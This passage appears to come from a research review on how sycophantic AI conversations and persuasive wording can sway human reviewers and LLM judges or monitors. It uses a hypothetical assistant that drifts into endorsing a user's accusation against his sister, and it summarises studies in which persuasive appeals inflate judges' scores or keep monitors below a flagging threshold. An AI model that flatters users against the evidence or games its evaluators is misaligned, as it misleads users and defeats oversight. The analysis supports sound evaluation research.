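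This complicates the division between applying the wrong standard and adopting the record's framing. A reviewer who reads the inheritance conversation to judge whether the assistant was kind is in much the same position as a moderator who rates headlines for interest. The reviewer reads the accusation against the sister repeatedly while thinking about something else. Besides producing a wrong score, applying the wrong standard could leave the reviewer more inclined to believe the accusation when someone later asks about accuracy.

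The experiments differ from transcript review in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker for a reviewer. Participants saw each headline once before the test, whereas the reviewer reads the accusation in dozens of turns. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of repeated exposure added up. But the reviewer also knows that every repetition comes from the same two parties, and may get tired of it.

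#### What former moderators told The Verge

Lin and colleagues describe a 2019 report in The Verge that moderators had begun to embrace fringe theories from the posts they reviewed. Some former moderators said the material had gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust or stop believing that 9/11 was a terrorist attack.

If repetition changed the moderators' beliefs, it had a far larger effect over months of work than in one shift at TaskUs. That is possible, but the reports can't establish it, because they come from people who chose to talk to a journalist and have no comparison group of similar people in other jobs. The moderators may also have been persuaded by the arguments and images in conspiracy posts, or by one another. The reports are a good reason to run an experiment like Lin and colleagues', and they suggest following reviewers for longer than an afternoon, but they don't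 show how often a reviewer's beliefs change.

### Where the camera points

Police interrogations provide an unusually clean example of framing because a film crew can record one event from several positions at once. The psychologist Daniel Lassiter and his collaborators used this to study how viewers judge whether a suspect confessed voluntarily or gave in to pressure from the detective.

The blog Grits for Breakfast (2007) describes an experiment in which judges and 24 law-enforcement officers watched a mock confession. The camera showed only the suspect, only the detective, or both. Both groups considered the confession more voluntary when they saw only the suspect than in either other version. Lassiter commented that expertise and professional training do not readily overcome this bias.

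The framing of a record can also affect a verdict. *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers and colleagues) found that camera perspective changed mock jurors' verdicts in a realistic simulated trial, and that an instruction from the judge did not remove the effect. *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations* (Lassiter, Ware and colleagues, 2009) found the same bias in two later experiments with real police recordings.

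The type of police camera can also affect how people judge intent. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* reports that observers can judge an act less intentional when they see it through a body camera worn by the person acting than when they see the same incident through a dashboard camera, partly because a body camera shows so little of its wearer. People seem to attribute more responsibility to someone they can see.

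In the inheritance conversation, the brother's account may work like footage from a camera he is wearing. It constantly presents his sister as someone who delays, withholds and takes, and may give much less attention to his own conduct. A reader might then see intent in her slow replies, where a fuller account would show that she was busy or grieving.

The analogy to camera perspective is the weakest one, since a transcript has no camera. *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) describes three experiments that suggest the bias arises in how viewers perceive the scene, not in how they reason about it afterwards. If so, there is no particular reason to expect the same bias in people reading a transcript. Text can also give one person more prominence than another, but a separate experiment would be needed to test whether this biases readers.

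The comparison is more useful for deciding what to show a reviewer. A full transcript resembles the version with both people in the frame, because the reviewer sees what the brother wrote and how the assistant replied. If a developer passes on only the assistant's messages to save reading time, the reviewer can't see how hard the brother pressed for agreement, much as viewers who saw only the suspect couldn't see what the detective did. The letter at turn 78 would look like the assistant's own idea, and the reviewer might judge the assistant more harshly than a reviewer who had read both sides.

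### Readers of AI conversations

None of these experiments used a conversation with an AI. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of such conversations, but on the people who took part in them, who correspond to the brother rather than the reviewer.

Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned 616 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups spoke with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In one of these groups the model had no assigned position, and in the other two it was told to maintain one side or the other. The fourth group recorded their own views without talking to a model. Everyone rated their opinion on an 11-point scale before and after.

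Compared with the group that had no conversation, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model argued for that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued the opposite. Even the model without an assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge, either by agreeing or by softening its disagreement until little remained. By that standard, 98.2% of the conversations without an assigned position and about 87% of the others were sycophantic. Sycophancy was associated with a better mood, a stronger sense of being in agreement with the model and a belief that the model was persuasive, but not with a larger change of opinion.

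That last result is weak evidence, because Frantzi and colleagues didn't assign sycophancy at random and had few conversations without it for comparison. They estimated its effect on opinion at −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25. That estimate is compatible with an effect of nearly half a point in either direction, which is larger than the shift the model produced by arguing that feminism had gone too far. Agreement might also push people with opposite views further apart, so that the shifts cancel out in an average. Frantzi and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on a person's starting opinion and found no significant evidence that it did, but the shortage of conversations without sycophancy limits this test too.

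The finding about mood applies to reviewers indirectly, because a transcript records how the user reacted as well as what the assistant said. If the brother thanks the assistant warmly and calls it the only one who understands him, a reviewer may take this as evidence of good help. But sycophancy seems to raise this kind of satisfaction whether or not the advice is sound. Reviewers can make this mistake even if they don't like flattery themselves.

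Frantzi and colleagues coded 57 of these conversations by hand to develop and check their automated coding, and a second person independently coded 19 of them. Human readers can evidently recognize sycophancy when they have a definition and are looking for it. But the coders didn't also read versions with the flattery removed, so their codes can't show whether the wording influenced any other judgement they might have made.

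None of this work directly tests whether a sycophantic AI conversation sways a human outside reader. Studies of lawyers' arguments and repeated headlines give reason to expect some effect, and studies of camera angles give weaker support. On that evidence, the brother's uncontested story is a greater danger to the reviewer than the assistant's compliments. The assistant's agreement may add to that danger by making the story more familiar and making it seem better supported.

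A real failure of review is harder to interpret than any of these experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was, in the company's words as quoted by Frantzi and colleagues, "noticeably more sycophantic". The updated model tended to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger. The withdrawal doesn't show why OpenAI's earlier checks, whatever they were, hadn't prevented the release. The agreeable replies may have won over the people who read them, or those people may have noticed the change but failed to persuade their colleagues that it mattered. They may also have been scoring something else, such as whether users seemed pleased.

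## How language models judge sycophantic conversations

Language models now do much of this reviewing, partly because they are cheap. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $13.55 for having a model judge 2,964 short conversations, less than half a cent each. We can't infer from the experiments on human readers whether such a judge would adopt the brother's view of his sister, because a model processes a transcript differently.

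### What the judge has in its context

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes the probabilities for each token from its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the transcript and the verdict so far.

This process does not store the facts of a case separately from the way people told them. The half-sentence about care-home fees at turn 31 and the remark at turn 62 about what the sister took both enter the calculation as text. A capable model will weigh them differently and can discount a claim because of who made it, but this discounting is learned and varies with the model and the wording. Once the model has written "the sister's deception" in its verdict, that phrase also influences the sentences after it.

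The layout of the transcript also matters. Developers train chat models on text with special markers that show where each user or assistant turn begins. If a developer loaded the inheritance conversation with those markers and then added a question about the assistant's conduct, the judge would answer as the assistant, with turns 4 and 78 as its own earlier words. If the developer instead pasted all 80 turns into one message, with a label in front of each, the judge would read them as an outsider.

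Some judge prompts emphasize that the judge is outside the conversation. The prompt in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the judge the role of a critic and renames the user and the assistant "conversation partner 1" and "conversation partner 2". This way, neither party is called "assistant", the label the judge normally has.

### The same disagreement from inside and outside

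Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how much this position matters. They had eight models answer 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five public datasets, reasoning step by step. When two models disagreed, the researchers paired their worked answers. They chose pairs so that the model under test had been right in about half of them, which gave 328 to 594 pairs per model.

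They then presented each disagreement in two ways. In the rebuttal condition, the model's own answer was already in the conversation, and a user replied with the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In the judge condition, the model received the question and both worked answers in a single message and had to pick the correct one.

Kim and Khashabi measured how often the model ended up with the other answer. They also calculated this rate separately for cases where the model had started out right and where it had started out wrong:

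$$F_c = 100 \cdot P(R_f = R_r \mid R_i \text{ correct}) \qquad F_i = 100 \cdot P(R_f = R_r \mid R_i \text{ incorrect})$$

R_i is the model's initial answer, R_r is the rival answer, and R_f is the model's final answer. A high F_c is bad because the model often gave up a correct answer, while a high F_i is good because the answer it changed was wrong.

| Model | Chose the rival answer: rebuttal (%) | Chose the rival answer: judge (%) | Gave up a correct answer: rebuttal (%) | Gave up a correct answer: judge (%) |
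|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6 | 46.1 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0 | 56.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1 | 40.6 | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9 | 53.4 | 66.7 | 35.5 |
| Average | 56.1 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 31.1 |

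Seven of the eight models yielded to an argument more often when it came from a user than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison, although the difference for DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance. The difference was largest for the Llama models. GPT-4o mini yielded significantly more often in the side-by-side comparison.

On average, models gave up a correct answer (F_c) in 45% of cases as participants and 31% as judges. Judges also gave up wrong answers (F_i) less often, in about 55.7% of cases compared with 66.4% for participants. Kim and Khashabi subtract F_c from F_i to get a correction rate, which was 21.1 points for participants and 24.6 for judges. Models were therefore considerably harder to persuade when judging from outside the conversation, but only slightly better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

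Besides the model's position, the two conditions differed in their instructions. The judge had to analyse both lines of reasoning before concluding, whereas the model writing the rebuttal only had to produce a letter. Some of the judge's advantage may come from having the chance to reason before answering.

Other evidence suggests that it also matters whose opinion the model is reading. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agree with a wrong opinion substantially less often when the prompt attributes it to "they" instead of "I". A pasted transcript falls between the two, since the brother still writes "I" but addresses someone else, so it isn't clear whether a judge would treat him more like the "I" or the "they".

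#### What this means for a monitor

A monitor that reads the inheritance conversation as a document is in roughly the judge's position. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that it will resist the brother's view better than the assistant did, but not that it is safe, because the models still preferred a wrong argument to their own correct one in nearly a third of cases. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better at both tasks.

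In one respect, a monitor also has a harder job than Kim and Khashabi's judge, which saw two answers side by side, each with its own reasoning. A monitor reading the inheritance conversation has no full rival case to compare. The brother and the assistant argue one side for dozens of turns, and the innocent explanation appears only as a list at turn 4 and half a sentence at turn 31.

In *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, models took the client's version of events as their premise and used real legal knowledge to support it, producing a professional-looking memo based on an untested story. The benchmark also included the court's view of the facts, without which it could not have distinguished a model that tested the client's story from one that adopted it. A monitor reading the brother's messages has no court record, but it can still check whether the assistant was more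 certain than the evidence in the conversation justified.

The wording of the challenge also mattered. In Kim and Khashabi's most persuasive message, the user wrote that the answer should be C and gave no reasoning, and models switched 84.5% of the time. When formally asked to assess the answer "C", again without any reasoning, they switched only 24.1% of the time. The formal request also reminded the model to consider its earlier analysis, which probably explains part of the gap. These rates are for models challenged by a user, so they show what might have happened to the assistant in the inheritance conversation, but they don't show how a judge would respond to persuasive wording.

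### What models say to a user and about a user

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 400 posts from another forum, where people share unpopular opinions. These posts are much closer to a family quarrel than questions with a correct answer are.

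Seven models responded to each post in two ways. For the independent evaluation, each model received the post with a request to comment on the narrator's actions or opinion, as if the narrator were someone other than the user. Li and colleagues used five wordings of this request and kept the majority verdict. For the user-facing response, each model received the same post as a message from a user, with no instructions.

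When the models judged the conflicts as outsiders, they often criticised the narrator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that the narrator had acted wrongly in 94% of the conflicts, Llama 3.3 70B in 87.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 58%. Much of this criticism disappeared when the narrator was the user. Llama dropped 46.3% of its critical judgements, GPT-5 40.6% and Claude 27.7%, the lowest rate of the seven models. The models rarely changed in the other direction, and Llama did so on only one post out of 25 (4.0%).

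Part of this difference may come from how Li and colleagues scored the replies. They counted any reply that didn't imply wrongdoing as a verdict in the user's favour, but in the user-facing condition nobody had asked for a verdict. A model that responded to the story without judging anyone would therefore be counted as siding with the user.

That objection doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' second experiment, which compared user-facing responses with each other. They added a note that the user had recently been feeling a particular emotion, such as loneliness, distress or joy. A note about loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Positive moods also made the models more lenient, but negative moods generally had a larger effect.

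With the unpopular opinions, models rarely went from disagreeing to agreeing. They more often moved to partial disagreement or to no position, and the emotional notes mainly increased moves to no position. For GPT-4o, a note that the user was angry raised the rate at which disagreement turned into no position by 63.2 points. The assistant in the inheritance conversation does something similar in its reply to turn 31. It sympathizes about the cold letter and passes over the care-home fees, and a judge that looks only for agreement would miss this.

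For anyone setting up a monitor, the encouraging part is that a model can state a criticism as an outsider that it would keep from the user. A developer might even use the same model that flattered the brother to review the conversation, provided that it reads the conversation as somebody else's. (Models may also judge work more kindly when they take it for their own, which is a separate bias.)

But the outsiders in this experiment read only the narrator's post, not an assistant's replies agreeing with it, so the results can't show how a long series of such replies would affect their judgement. Li and colleagues also added the emotional notes only to the user-facing condition, so we don't know whether a monitor that read about the grief of the brother in our example would go easier on his accusation. The spread from 58% to 94% means that a developer who replaces one judge with another may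 change the standard without meaning to.

### Judges that score sycophancy

Several research teams have used model judges to score sycophancy, and some have checked the scores against human ones. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study of advice about romantic relationships, has the most detailed comparison.

Choi and colleagues wrote 300 base prompts and rephrased each in eight ways. In four versions, the user was undecided, like a jealous partner who doesn't know whether to stop feeling jealous. The other four, which they call flipped, presupposed that the user was right, so the same partner says "I think these feelings are valid." GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each answered all 2,400 prompts and then the follow-up question "Are you sure?", for a total of 9,600 replies of at most 100 tokens each.

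In this research, flipping usually means rewriting the conflict from the other person's point of view. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats a model as morally sycophantic if it tells both parties to a conflict that they did nothing wrong, which is inconsistent. In the inheritance dispute, a researcher using that test would give the assistant the sister's account and see whether it sided with her too. Choi and colleagues instead kept the same speaker, to avoid mixing in biases about gender or relationship roles. Their version would change the brother's question from "Did she cheat me?" to "She cheated me, didn't she?"

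The researchers scored the replies by hand and compared their scores with those of three model judges. One score, which they call framing sycophancy, records whether a reply accepts the user's premise without questioning it. This is the closest to the problem of a captured reviewer. The table gives the share of GPT-5 Mini's replies that each scorer classed as accepting the premise. Each range covers four ways of phrasing the prompt.

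| Replies by GPT-5 Mini | Human scorers | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply, open prompt | 0.51–0.87 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.69–0.74 |
| First reply, flipped prompt | 0.56–0.78 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Follow-up reply, open prompt | 0.60–0.81 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Follow-up reply, flipped prompt | 0.93–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.53–0.65 |

Choi and colleagues concluded that Gemini 3 Flash was unreliable on framing because, as the table shows, it rated nearly every reply as accepting the user's premise. These ratings happen to match the human scores in the bottom row.

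Claude 3 Haiku was the preferred judge for this score, and its rates on first replies stayed within 0.19 of the human rates. But its rates hardly changed between the rows, while the human rates rose sharply after the follow-up to a flipped prompt. A judge that outputs "yes" about two-thirds of the time regardless of the input will look accurate wherever the true rate is about two-thirds. The largest gap was in Gemini 3 Flash's follow-up replies to one kind of flipped prompt, where the human rate was 0.91 and Claude 3 Haiku's was 0.33.

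The two judges mostly made opposite errors. Gemini 3 Flash raised false alarms, whereas a judge that had adopted the user's framing would be expected to miss sycophancy. Claude 3 Haiku's misses in the bottom row are consistent with that expectation, since they occur where the user assumes he is right and the assistant goes along with it. But a judge that was simply insensitive to the difference would make the same errors.

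Choi and colleagues report agreement between judges and humans only as differences between average scores, which don't show which replies the judges got wrong. A judge and a human who each mark half the replies as sycophantic would agree perfectly by this measure even if they marked opposite halves. The framing score also doesn't record whether the premise deserved to be questioned, so a reply that accepts a reasonable premise counts as sycophantic.

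No model was clearly the best judge across the other scores. Gemini 3 Flash was mostly close to the human scorers on emotional validation and on vague, indirect advice, where Claude 3 Haiku did badly. Choi and colleagues therefore used different judges for different scores.

### Judging the last turn or every turn

Nogueira and colleagues built a benchmark to find out what opinions models express on contested topics and how easily users change them. A model playing the user talks to an assistant for five exchanges in Brazilian Portuguese about one of 38 topics, from the death penalty to homeopathy. The simulated user supports a claim about the topic, opposes it or is undecided. A judge, Qwen3.5-397B, reads the whole transcript and classifies the assistant's final reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it, staying neutral or refusing to engage.

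An assistant counts as sycophantic on a topic if it ends up agreeing with a claim when the user supports it and disagreeing with the same claim when the user opposes it. Across 13 assistants, the median rate was 50% of topics when the user asked for the assistant's opinion and 79% when the user argued a side without asking.

Nogueira and colleagues also had the judge classify each of the five replies in a sample of 300 conversations, showing it the transcript up to that point. All five replies received the same verdict in only 31.5% of the 289 conversations where every verdict was valid. Among conversations where the user had taken a side, 44% began with a reply that didn't match the user's position and ended with one that did.

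A judge's report that covers only the final reply shows the assistant's final position but not that the position changed. In the inheritance conversation, that change is most of the evidence against the assistant, because the accusation at turn 78 might look justified on its own.

The judges were fairly consistent. When four models classified the final replies of 300 conversations, all four agreed on 70.3% and at least three agreed on 91.3%. Agreement between any two ranged from 77.7% to 90.0%. Qwen3.5 gave the same verdict in 275 of 299 cases (92.0%) when asked to use a different output format and give its reasons first. When the conversations themselves were rerun, the verdict stayed the same in only 117 of 148 repeats (79.1%).

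The judges' consistency doesn't show that they were accurate, and this comparison included no human verdicts to check them against. If a one-sided transcript influenced all four judges in the same way, they would agree on a wrong verdict. The judges' task was also mostly descriptive. A reviewer who firmly believes that the sister stole the money can still report correctly that the assistant took the brother's side. The belief distorts the review when the reviewer has to decide whether the assistant should have taken his side.

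The turn-by-turn comparison can't show whether the earlier turns influenced the judge either. The judge always saw everything before the reply it was classifying, so a change in its verdict could reflect a change in the assistant, the judge or both. Showing a judge the same final reply with and without the earlier turns would separate these explanations, as long as the reply made sense by itself.

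Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give their judge the harder task of reading a whole conversation of five user messages and five replies and deciding, among other things, whether the assistant changed its position without a new reason. The user's insistence or distress doesn't count as a reason. In one example, similar to the inheritance example, a user suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the assistant should keep saying that nobody has shown intent until the user provides evidence of it.

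Pulipaka and colleagues score sympathy separately. Under their rules, acknowledging the brother's grief would count in the assistant's favour, while drafting a letter that accuses his sister of theft would count against it. This should help with reviewers who apply the wrong standard and reward an assistant for being kind. A judge that had accepted the brother's account could still go wrong, because it might treat each of his complaints as new evidence that justifies the assistant's growing certainty.

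*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) makes the comparison even easier by giving its judges the correct answer, the model's original reasoning, and what the model said after a user pressured it. The inheritance reviewer has turn 4 for comparison but no correct answer.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only a transcript's sycophancy and measures the effect on a model judge's verdict. The evidence that sycophantic transcripts can capture a model judge is therefore indirect.

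One reason may be that the experiment is harder to design than it sounds. If a researcher rewrites the assistant's replies to flatter the brother less, the assistant has behaved better, and a good judge should give a different verdict. The researcher therefore has to ask a question whose right answer is the same in both versions, such as how strong the evidence against the sister is or whether the advice at turn 4 was sound. If the judge's answer changed with the flattery, that would be a framing effect.

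*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one of the nearest published experiments. A model wrote two replies to the same conversation, one that met a given criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. In the remaining 44.4%, it gave both replies the same verdict. This is a small model, and stronger judges would presumably do better. But the result shows that a judge that keeps its verdict when the wording changes isn't necessarily resistant, because it may also keep its verdict when a change should matter.

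*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) also varied the judge's own sycophancy. It had models debate questions with known answers before a judge instructed to show one of eight levels of sycophancy. The level made little difference to accuracy. Telling a monitor to be less agreeable may therefore not help as much as hoped, although debates over exam questions contain little of the one-sided storytelling in the brother's messages.

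*GAUGE* (2026) raises the separate concern that a judge can agree closely with people and still measure the wrong thing. Three people rated 150 transcripts of task-oriented agents for satisfaction, and two model judges matched their ratings almost as closely as the people matched one another (correlations of 0.846 and 0.827, compared with 0.85). But satisfaction was almost unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. When the researchers deliberately made an agent worse, its success score fell from 0.66 to 0.05 while satisfaction barely changed. If a developer checks a monitor only against human ratings of how pleasant a conversation was, the monitor could pass even if it rates the assistant in the inheritance case favorably.

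### Length as a rival explanation

A monitor that reads all 80 turns and flags nothing may simply have missed the care-home fees. This is a serious possibility, because researchers reported in 2026 that frontier models used as monitors miss more in very long transcripts.

Length can also bias a judge without hiding anything from it. Kim and Khashabi cite earlier studies in which models preferred longer answers to shorter ones of similar quality. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) has judges choose the more successful of two conversations, then compares them with a rule that always picks the longer transcript. A judge that can't beat this rule hasn't shown that it understands the conversations.

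Length doesn't explain all of these results, however. Kim and Khashabi's judge and rebuttal conditions used the same worked answers, so the difference between 43.6% and 56.1% can't come from longer arguments. Their most persuasive message was one of the shortest. They also had another model score the reasoning in 319 disagreements, and models were more likely to switch when the rival argument was better, which suggests they were responding to more than its length. In Choi and colleagues' study, the judges made large errors about framing even though no reply was longer than 100 tokens.

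These results show that judges can fail on short conversations. They can't show how much length contributes to failure in long ones, because the conversations that Nogueira's and Pulipaka's teams studied have only ten messages each, an eighth as many as the inheritance conversation.

Comparing short and long conversations from real use wouldn't show whether a monitor misses more in the long ones because of the extra text or the extra agreement, since long conversations may also be more sycophantic. When users in Nogueira and colleagues' benchmark asked for an opinion and kept pressing, the share of replies that matched the user's side rose from 22% at the first reply to 71% at the fifth. Testing the monitor on a neutral transcript of the same length would help separate the two causes.

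## Persuasive wording and the scores of automated judges

Several teams have given a model judge the same piece of work twice, once in plain wording and once in persuasive wording, to see whether the score changes. It usually does, often by a few percent, but making the wording more persuasive doesn't reliably increase the change. Nobody seems to have run the more complex experiment of varying only the flattery in a long transcript and measuring the judge's verdict.

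### Keeping the content fixed

Comparing persuasive essays with plain ones wouldn't settle much, because people who write well often have better ideas too. Researchers therefore make two versions of one piece of work and subtract the scores:

$$\Delta = s(c, w_1) - s(c, w_0)$$

Here c is the content, w₀ the original wording, w₁ the persuasive wording and s the judge's score. If the judge scores only the content, Δ will average zero. Otherwise Δ is the effect of the framing on the judge's score, in points.

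A researcher can add a persuasive sentence and leave the rest of the text alone, but this also makes the text longer, and the judge might react to any extra sentence. Rewriting the whole text looks more natural but can change what it claims. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) applies a similar design to 500 criminal cases, keeping the background and evidence the same while giving simulated jurors different defendants.

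### Seven appeals in wrong mathematics

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, took up to 100 questions from each of five mathematics benchmarks and 40 from a sixth. The questions ranged from elementary arithmetic to university statistics. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors, and people checked that a reader could still follow the reasoning. Fourteen model judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence.

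The sentences made seven kinds of appeal. For each appeal, the table covers 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, using the four judges in the main results. The last column is a simple average of the 24 published changes.

| Appeal | What it invokes | Scores rose (of 24) | Average rise, counting only rises | Average change, all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge's supposed earlier verdicts | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
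| Reciprocity | The writer's effort, which deserves a fair return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | The judge's role as a logical model | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert's approval | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge's own expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Widespread agreement | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer's difficulties | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report the average rise only for combinations where the score went up. Including the falls changes the averages for the weaker appeals. Pity and majority then lowered scores on average, and flattery barely raised them, even though it praised the judge directly.

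The paper's headline figure, average inflation of up to 8%, is the largest rise that any of these four judges showed on any benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean score on 40 competition questions rose from 3.88 to 4.19 after appeals to consistency. Some smaller judges' scores rose more. The smallest Llama model's mean score on the same questions rose by 53% after appeals to authority, which probably reflects the model's weakness more than the appeal's strength.

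Hwang and colleagues call GPT-4o the most robust judge. Persuasive appeals raised its scores by at most 4.2% and lowered them in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, for an average drop of about 0.7%. But a judge that lowers a solution's score for claiming popular support is still reacting to something other than the mathematics, much like a reviewer who condemns good advice because it comes with cloying compliments.

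Larger models weren't reliably safer, though the smallest models were still among the worst. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave inflated scores more often than the version with 8 billion, and GPT-4o did so more often than GPT-4o mini.

The remaining tests used one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B. Combining appeals to consistency and identity raised its scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for consistency alone. When the judge compared two solutions to the same question, an appeal to consistency raised the first solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. The second solution's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so the appeal mostly turned ties into wins.

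A warning to ignore persuasion helped against appeals to consistency and pity but not against appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make things worse, because the judge often repeated the persuasive language in its reasoning, where it can influence the score a second time.

Hwang and colleagues report no control with a harmless extra sentence, so part of each rise may come from the added text itself. Added text can't be the whole explanation, though, since some appeals raised scores and others lowered them.

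### Why mathematics is a clean test and a poor stand-in

A persuasive sentence doesn't make a wrong calculation correct, so the judge clearly shouldn't change its score because of one. But the scores don't measure correctness alone, because the instructions also asked for clarity and completeness. That may be why the four main judges gave wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 before anyone added a persuasive appeal.

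In the inheritance conversation, the reviewer has to consider wording as well, because the assistant's fault is that it grew more certain without better evidence. A judge that ignored wording would miss this. The reviewer also has no answer key, a difficulty that *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes for models that help decide legal cases. Such a model should be open to a compelling argument without being too impressionable, but a hard question has no known answer to show whether the model was rightly persuaded or too easily swayed.

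Hwang's sentences are also addressed to the judge, whereas the assistant praises the brother. The dialogue format alone can change a verdict. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues found in *DialDefer* that models judge the same claim differently when the question attributes it to a speaker. The percentages from mathematics are therefore a poor basis for predicting how often a monitor would clear the assistant.

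### How a small shift changes a pass rate

Whether a 3% rise matters depends on how the developer uses the score. Developers often set a pass mark, and even a small rise can turn a fail into a pass.

Suppose a judge gives wrong solutions an average of 3.0 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a bell-shaped spread, and the pass mark is 3.5. The share of wrong solutions that pass is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{3.5 - \mu}{0.5}\right)$$

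where μ is the average score and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With μ at 3.0, about 160 of every 1,000 wrong solutions pass. If persuasive wording raises every score by 3.2% of the average, μ becomes 3.1 and about 210 pass. After a rise of 8%, about 300 pass, nearly twice as many as before.

With a pass mark of 4.5, the 3.2% rise would let through only one or two more wrong solutions in 1,000, because few of them score near that mark. This example uses invented numbers and treats every score as rising equally. The average could also rise because a few solutions gained a lot, and the number of new passes could then be quite different.

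A monitor that flags conversations also has a threshold. If the inheritance conversation's concern score is just above it, a small drop in the score means nobody will look at the conversation.

### Bold and cautious versions of the same paper

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested newer judges on a task closer to ordinary reviewing. They selected 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, taking 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper along six rhetorical dimensions, with two opposing versions for each dimension. For evidence framing, one version emphasized the comparisons that favoured the paper's method and the other played them down. The researchers instructed the models to preserve the methods, reported values and findings.

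Including the originals and some combined and repeated rewrites, there were 4,200 manuscripts. Five models reviewed them: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how much the overall rating, out of 10, changed from the original paper's.

| What the rewrite varied | Bolder or fuller version | More cautious or plainer version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
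| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The judges responded to how strongly a paper presented its evidence, novelty and scope, while ornate language made almost no difference. For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. Li and colleagues count a rating of 6 or more as a weak acceptance, and the share of papers that reached it was higher for the bolder versions by 13 percentage points for evidence, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope.

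The evidence and novelty rewrites also affected the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation, so the judges seem to have treated confidence as a sign of scientific merit. A judge with the same bias might score the firm conclusion at turn 78 of the inheritance conversation higher than the careful list at turn 4, though nobody has tested this.

The gaps were generally wider when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting than when GPT-5.5 did. Combining all six favourable rewrites raised scores under the standard instructions by 0.29 points for Opus 4.8's versions, but by only 0.02 for GPT-5.5's. Stacking persuasive features is evidently less dependable than Hwang's results for one judge suggest.

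The results also depended on the reviewing model. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini gave the most variable responses, and GPT-5.5 varied less. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to score rewritten papers lower, whichever direction the rewrite took. The judges generally agreed on which version of a paper they preferred, even when they disagreed about whether it was better than the original.

Whether rewording raised or lowered the judge's score depended strongly on the score it gave the original paper. Emphasizing the evidence raised scores between 1 and 3 by an average of 1.05 points under the standard instructions, but lowered scores between 8 and 10 by 0.19. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because an unusually low score is partly bad luck and a second review of almost any version will tend to be higher. How highly human reviewers rated the paper made no consistent difference to how much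 the wording changed the judge's score.

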